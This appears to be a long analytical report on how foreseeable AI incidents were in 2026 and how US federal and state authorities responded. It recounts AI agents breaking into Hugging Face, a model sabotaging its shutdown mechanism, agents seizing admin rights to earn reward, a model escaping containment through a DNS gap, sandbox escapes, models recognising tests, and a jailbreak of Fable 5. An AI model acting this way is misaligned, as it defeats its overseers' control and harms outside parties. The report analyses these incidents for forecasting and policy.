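Calling OpenAI negligent assumes that it could have expected its agents to attack another company. Someone might foresee the kind of incident without knowing when it will happen or which model will cause it, so some people are too sweeping when they reply that nobody can predict AI incidents. Before 2026, researchers were often right about the kind of incident, but they were mostly vague about the timing and said almost nothing about which model would be responsible.

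### Kind, timing and model

In 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which warned that AI systems might earn their rewards in unintended ways and do damage while pursuing a goal. A much closer precedent for the Hugging Face intrusion came in September 2024, when OpenAI described how its o1 model had handled a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to launch a new copy of the target that printed the answer. Both cases combined a broken task, a badly secured system and a model that found another way to score. *Will there be warning shots?* lists the o1 episode among the signs already visible in August 2025.

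In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that critics dismissed such findings as too contrived to predict real behaviour, and that models have since attacked real targets without anyone asking them to.

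The record of predicting dangerous behaviour probably looks better than it is, because people remember the warnings that came true. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were mostly wrong for years. Earlier warnings also left out much of what made July's intrusion serious. Researchers had mostly studied one model at a time, while OpenAI's agents worked as a group, at one point passing messages through the names of folders on a software server.

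Timing is much harder to foresee. The 2016 warning came about ten years before the intrusion. Eleven months before the intrusion, *Will there be warning shots?* declined to predict whether major warnings would come at all, saying this was not "an easy call". One of the few dated forecasts is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It described a model that, in January 2027, could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date. The comparison is loose, because the scenario was about a model's ability to survive on its own and the real agents were trying to get good test scores. Still, the forecast date was only months too late, which is fairly good for this sort of forecast.

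Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have predicted which model would do most of the damage, because it was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. Anyone relying on published tests would have suspected a different model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would have expected Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to be the one that sent the police a false murder tip.

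OpenAI itself was in a better position. After the intrusion, it searched its training records and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the runs that produced the prototype. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which earned it a reward. A developer that measured the rise in probing during training would have had reason to worry about this particular model before testing its hacking skill.

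### Whether OpenAI had been warned

Some people inside OpenAI were apparently worried. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a Financial Times report based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. They said OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic on cybersecurity. Some said the company had been warned that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", after earlier tests showed that models could escape their environments and attempt real damage.

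The evidence for a different warning is firmer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report based on emails its reporters had seen. Months before the intrusion, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

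The emails are about monitoring and don't show that anyone objected to the training methods. The claim that someone did object depends on unnamed sources, though OpenAI's technical report makes it more believable by confirming that training had rewarded the behaviour. Both warnings concerned a kind of failure, and neither, as reported, included a date.

Newport, the computer scientist who had called Mythos a modest improvement, finds the staff's reported lack of surprise reassuring. He argues that nothing fundamentally new or frightening happened, because people who run such tests already knew that agents make unpredictable plans. He quotes ExploitGym, which reports that agents frequently succeeded through a different flaw from the one they had been given. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, but it isn't very reassuring, because an accurate warning doesn't make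 a company any safer if the company ignores it.

### What a clean test can rule out

One success in a test before release is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that a model won't do something is much harder. Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times and it never tries to break out. If the true rate of attempts is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only rates above about 1%. At a 1% rate, the agent would make about 10,000 attempts in a million runs.

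Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. A clean result across the 54,000 programming tasks that OpenAI simulated for Astra would still allow about 56 failures per million. To lower that limit to one per million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. Such a limit may be acceptable for rudeness or sloppy code, but it is a poor guarantee against a failure that would do serious harm even if it happened only once.

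The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make tests more realistic by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast and compared it with the model's behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

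For problems whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time for the same categories. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. This is useful, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well. The method was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its worst prediction was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2.

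These forecasts covered common, mostly minor faults in chat. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a disaster that occurs once in 10 million (the chance is about 10%). Their main results also exclude both OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and business customers who connect the models to their own software.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the systems they work on. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. That is impressive for routine work, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws unknown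 to the software's makers, and a model that imitates a server's replies is unlikely to reproduce an unknown flaw in the real server.

A model can also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so while working. In tests of honesty and obedience, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated conversations came much closer to the real figures, which is perhaps the best argument for using them.

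If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, repeating the same test won't show how it behaves the rest of the time, even if it passes three million times.

Testing tied to a launch also misses internal use, as Helen Toner argued in Fortune (2026). The research prototype had no release date, so nothing would have triggered such a test.

### The test made from the last incident

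OpenAI built the test to find out whether a model would repeat July's behaviour. It placed the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, where the usual safeguards monitored the model but did not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI reports that Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't just giving up. In a separate test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

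The gap between 56% and zero is far too large to be luck, which suggests that OpenAI fixed a real problem. But if the test had 300 runs, Astra's result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1% in the same situation.

The result is much weaker evidence about different situations. OpenAI had worked hard to make Astra respect security restrictions, so the test covered a weakness the company already knew about. If the method used in July accounts for a tenth of the ways an agent could cause a serious incident, eliminating it reduces the total risk by only a tenth. An incident that surprised everyone also gives little help in predicting the next unexpected one.

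The next incident came on 20 September, 19 days after OpenAI published these results, when one of its internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The model was not being tested on hacking, and it did not need to attack another company to reach the chatbot.

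OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training, tests and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to retrain the model involved from the start.

TechSpot does not identify the model as Astra, so the escape doesn't contradict Astra's result. It does show that a developer can foresee a kind of behaviour and still be surprised by the details. After July, anyone could have predicted that an agent would again look for a forbidden way to finish a task, and OpenAI had monitors ready for it, but the company did not foresee the particular gap or the broken shutdown.

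### How likely a warning is

If nobody can predict the details of a catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether a smaller incident is likely to come first. Suppose survivable incidents and catastrophes both happen at random and at constant rates. The chance that a survivable incident comes first is then the rate of survivable incidents divided by the sum of the two rates. This chance is 9/(9 + 1), or nine in ten, if survivable incidents are nine times as frequent as catastrophes, and one in two if they are equally frequent.

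People may need more than one warning before they act. If survivable events are nine times as common as unsurvivable ones, the chance that the first three events are all survivable is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the two kinds are equally common, it is 12.5%. Waiting for a third serious incident before acting is therefore a considerable risk even under fairly comfortable assumptions.

The incidents so far are only weak evidence about the true ratio of catastrophes to lesser incidents. METR's collection of 44 incidents contains no catastrophe. If these were independent samples of everything that can go wrong, catastrophes would make up less than about 7% of events, at 95% confidence. But many of the 44 were minor, such as faked results, and could never have become disasters. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so any record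 people can observe will lack one.

The assumption of constant rates becomes less plausible as models become more capable. The table starts from a ratio of nine to one and shows the chance that an event at a given time would be survivable, under three assumptions about how the rates change each year.

| Years from now | Both rates double | Catastrophes double, survivable incidents stay level | Catastrophes double, survivable incidents halve |
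|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 53% | 12% |

When both rates double, a warning is just as likely to come first, but people have less time to respond to it. In the last column, models make fewer clumsy mistakes as they improve, but the remaining mistakes become more serious. In the extreme case, *Will there be warning shots?* argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" because a system that capable would not make an obvious blunder that people could stop.

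So far, more capable models seem to have caused more incidents, though survivable ones. TheZvi describes a case where OpenAI told a model to post its results only on Slack, while the task instructions said to submit them to the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted them to GitHub. Earlier models had faced the same obstacle and given up. They may have had the same tendency to follow the wrong instruction, but it caused no incident until a model was persistent enough to get past the sandbox.

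This is mildly encouraging for people who rely on warnings, because it suggests that models fail visibly while they are still fairly weak. But it depends on gradual progress, since a model much more capable than the last could skip the stage at which its failures are survivable. And if incidents become rarer, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether models have become safer or have moved towards the last column of the table.

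### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing its details. In his 1984 book, Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought this combination makes occasional serious accidents unavoidable. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each adds parts that can fail or interact with others.

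From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to disprove this. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and leave little room for error, yet have few serious accidents. The researchers found that staff constantly looked for small signs of trouble, practised for emergencies, and in a crisis let whoever knew most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. In a well-known case, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft until the crew found the tool, and its officers commended the sailor the next day.

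Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons and, somewhat to his own surprise, found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

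AI companies currently resemble Perrow's systems more than La Porte's organisations. OpenAI's agents shared software, passwords and messages in ways staff had not planned, and in September the automatic shutdown, itself a safety device, failed. But the carrier crew's habits would have helped in June, when on-call staff saw a real alert and let the run continue. They would also have helped earlier, when two employees raised concerns and executives prioritised the schedule. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step towards such habits.

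A developer can copy an aircraft carrier's practices only to a limited extent. Carrier crews practise the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a developer's models change every few months. A model may also find a way around a fix, which faulty wiring can't do. Good organisation would probably prevent many ordinary incidents, but it protects less well against a model with abilities that nobody has managed before.

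### What incident databases can add

Databases of past incidents are of limited use for predicting future ones, because incident counts don't measure risk. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mainly from news stories, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in such counts can mean that systems have become more dangerous, that people are using them more, or that journalists are paying more attention. If reported break-ins by agents triple while the number of agent runs grows fivefold, the rate per run has fallen by 40%.

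Better data exist for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it records how many miles the cars drive, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents in the news-based database. Reports in the database arrived on average 170 days late, and more than half of the months contained no incidents. They conclude that experts can use such a database to judge roughly whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or routine, but not to calculate how likely it is.

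The public doesn't know how many times agents have been run inside AI companies, and has no complete list of their failures. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, in an incident that closely resembled the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A database built from public reports would have missed the incident most useful for predicting the one in July.

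Entries can also mislead about which model was responsible. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names only GPT-5.6 Sol, though the unnamed research prototype did most of the damage. Databases are therefore best at showing which kinds of incident have already happened, and people could already foresee those kinds fairly well.

### Forecasts that could be proved wrong

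The dispute would be easier to settle if developers recorded their predictions before training or testing a model. A developer could state, for example, how likely the model is to gain unauthorised access to an outside system within 90 days. An independent body would hold the forecast and later publish the result. Williams and colleagues came close to this for GPT-5.4. They fixed their predictions before looking at the real figures, but they did so after the model's release and had changed their method in the meantime.

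Scoring the forecasts could then distinguish foresight from general pessimism. Suppose developers train 20 models and two of them break into outside systems. A forecaster who gave every model a 10% chance of doing so would get the overall rate right but wouldn't help developers decide which models to hold back. This forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, would be 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave those two models 60% and the others 5% would score about 0.02. If forecasters repeatedly scored that well, it would be hard to argue that nobody can tell which models will cause trouble. Their record would also help to estimate the chance that testing reveals a danger, and the value of waiting depends on that chance.

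Outsiders could make some of these forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a rough check of a developer's claims about a chatbot. To make similar forecasts for agents, outsiders would need access to internal records, including records of failures that never became public.

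Even a long series of scored forecasts would mostly concern small break-ins, because catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record. Using that record to judge the risk of a catastrophe would mean assuming that large failures have much the same causes as small ones. Perrow's work gives some support to this, but the assumption would fail for a model that avoided small failures because it had learned that people notice them.

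## How governments and the public responded in 2026

The US government restricted access to two of the most capable AI models in June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. After the disclosure, federal officials relied mostly on voluntary promises, and by early December Congress had passed no law on such models. People who count on an incident with victims to bring regulation would expect roughly the reverse.

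| Date | Step | Binding on developers? | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No | Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
| 12 June | Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until 30 June | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 25 June (reported) | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Not formally | The model's hacking ability |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Not law | Text drafted before OpenAI's disclosure, launched after it |
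| 29 September | Accord between the president and six companies | No | Unclear, though several incidents had preceded it |
| 3 December | First deadlines under the accord | No | Follow-up to the accord |
| Early December | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts under discussion | Not law | Several causes, probably including the incidents |

### An invitation after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order. That work must have begun around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* also links the order to concern about Mythos Preview, although the order doesn't name the model, and notes that the scheme closely resembles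 Project Glasswing.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so the review comes before even limited release. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

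An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Developers now work fast enough for the difference to matter. If a 90-day review of Astra had begun on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its doubts about the model, it would have lasted until 5 November, two months after the model's release.

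Mythos Preview seems to have put the review of new models on the agenda, and commercial worries determined how extensive that review would be. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks. It also finds no clear funding for some of the work.

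Another gap in the order became important in July. Developers can ask the government to classify a model that is still under development, but the 30-day review applies only if they plan to release it, so it would not have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out mandatory approval, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

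The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the report also made the White House worry about access from China.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. The company argued that recalling every model with a narrow weakness of this kind would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

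This is largely an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic later supported it with tests. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. A Chinese company therefore already had the ability that the government may have worried China would gain. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it reports that the government's own testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

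The government had a better case for a short pause than for the order it issued. Three days after launch, officials could not have been sure that the weakness was as narrow as Anthropic believed, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a more general one. A brief, reversible restriction while experts investigated would fit the argument for waiting. But the order also cut off the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to repair software, and the government did not tell Anthropic what evidence would get the order lifted.

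On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group had more than 100 members, including federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four promises when it announced the models' return:

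- to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic described some of these as continuations of existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by pressing it. Still, the company had learned that it could lose a product if it declined to cooperate.

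Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials a better basis for action than the existence of a jailbreak alone, but the companies drafting it would be setting the standard for judging their own products.

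Lawyers criticised the order mainly for its secrecy and breadth. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used this power for sales of computer chips to China, usually naming particular buyers, but had never before applied it to every foreign national in the world.

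It is also unclear why the government chose Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Some observers therefore suspected that the administration was singling the company out. The Amazon report explains the timing well enough, but nobody knows whether the same report about a model from a company on better terms with the administration would have led to the same order.

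The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Klonick cites, called export controls a de facto kill switch for the most capable models and said they raise serious due-process problems.

### The request about GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, news came that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government now handled models of that strength this way.

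OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. Fear of an order like the one against Anthropic must have made refusing less attractive, but it can't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company had been discussing the model with officials since before that order.

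GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a model being restricted for its abilities alone, since Axios reports no flaw in its safeguards and no incident. Fable 5's abilities had not been enough to make the US government intervene. The government had helped test that model's safeguards before launch, and stepped in only after the Amazon report.

Officials were focused on who would get access to GPT-5.6, but the more immediate danger was inside OpenAI. The day after the request became public, agents took over OpenAI's shared software service during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, and limiting customers' access to it could not have prevented the attack.

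### Washington after Hugging Face

The first federal reaction to OpenAI's 21 July disclosure was mild. In a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation.

Congress moved faster, at least in public. On 23 July Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects the bill's launch with the intrusion. But the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and three days before Hugging Face's. The incident could have affected when the sponsors presented the bill and how much attention it got, but probably not its contents. Research on focusing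 events would predict this pattern.

The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to shut those systems down. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

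The bill might not have covered the intrusion that prompted it. Its definition of a serious incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking skill. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once agents leave the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing".

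The events that OpenAI staff noticed around 26 May differ in that they began in training rather than in a test. If the bill had been law and these events had met its definition of a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report them to the government by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Hugging Face might still not have learned of the report, because the bill exempts such reports from public-records laws.

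The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies more legal protection than Anthropic had in June. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and would get an answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

Work on other proposals for reporting and audits also began before the disclosure. A House bill of 25 June would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two Republicans proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act, with a Democrat among its sponsors, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for independent audits, incident reports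 and assessments of catastrophic risk. A bill with these requirements can't have been written in the two days after the disclosure.

Further incidents kept AI legislation under discussion, but no bill passed. In an interview on 6 August, summarised by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued that new break-ins by agents made it urgent to pass his bill that year. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees, none of which had reached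 a vote of the full House.

### Promises from six companies

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry it out. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the force. The government may also let the industry create a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

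The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed with the companies on the first deadlines under the accord, which carries no penalties. By the end of the year, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

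The accord's contents suggest that the incidents influenced it, because outside audits and incident reports relate more closely to what went wrong at OpenAI than an off switch does. Its timing is weaker evidence, because the signing came nine days after another OpenAI model escaped from its training environment but also four weeks after OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Either event could have brought the companies and the White House together.

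### The states, and the bills of December

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued a statement about AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that this behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They had sponsored what they call the three strongest state laws on the most capable models.

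None of those laws was a response to the intrusion. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The Illinois law is closer in time, since the governor signed it in July 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But Illinois legislators normally finish passing bills by the end of May, so they almost certainly settled the text before OpenAI's disclosure.

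The legislators, who included some of the country's most successful sponsors of AI laws, used their warning shot to call on the companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, rather than to propose another law. They thought this appeal was the quickest remedy because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want it to replace legislation.

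By 4 December three federal bills were much stronger than anything on offer in July. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
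| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers internal use; allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The first version of FRONTIER aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. This is a real change in what politicians will accept, and Hashim and colleagues call it remarkable.

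The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor as well as Democratic ones. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model much sooner. By comparison, Anthropic announced three generations of its Mythos models in the seven months from April to November.

None of these bills is law, and members will have to reintroduce any that Congress hasn't passed by the time its new term begins in January. Their prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control Congress and AI was a major issue in the midterm campaign. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members are already planning for the new term.

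### What moved the federal government

The federal government imposed its only binding restriction of the year in June, after a demonstrated ability and a suspected flaw but no disaster. An incident with a real victim led to monitoring, bills and a voluntary accord, but no binding federal limits in the months after July. This record contradicts both the expectation that a government will act only after a disaster and the expectation that a moderate incident will bring binding limits.

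It is fairer to compare the same administration's responses to two models than to compare an executive order with an act of Congress, since a president can act in a day and a law takes months. On 12 June, the administration stopped people from using Fable 5 over a weakness that had harmed nobody. After 21 July, it left GPT-5.6 Sol on sale even though the model had helped to break into another company.

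Part of the explanation is legal. Export law lets the government control what foreigners can use, so it suits concerns that China will exploit a model. It is poorly suited to preventing a company's own agents from escaping a test, and no other federal law was as easy to apply to that problem. Officials also had some reason to treat Sol differently, since OpenAI had run the test without the public version's safeguards. The government's stronger reaction in June therefore doesn't prove that it found abilities more worrying than accidents, since it may have acted because it had a convenient legal power.

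In December, AI models' abilities again drew quick attention without anyone being harmed. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the NSA then called for "immediate" upgrades.

The intrusion probably affected the content of later bills more than the speed of federal action. The AI Kill Switch Act, drafted before the disclosure, leaves out structured testing. The SAFE AI Act, published four months after the disclosure, addresses two of the gaps that the intrusion exposed. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, and would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. The bill's sponsors could have thought of these provisions anyway, because researchers had been writing about internal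 use for some time, but the change fits the incident well.

There are too few cases to draw confident conclusions. The government had to respond to only one suspected flaw, at a company it was already quarrelling with, and one widely known break-in, which did limited damage. If a break-in had shut down hospitals, the government might have issued a binding order within hours. The administration ruled out mandatory approval in June, but by December it was running something close to it. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

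### Public opinion before the disclosure

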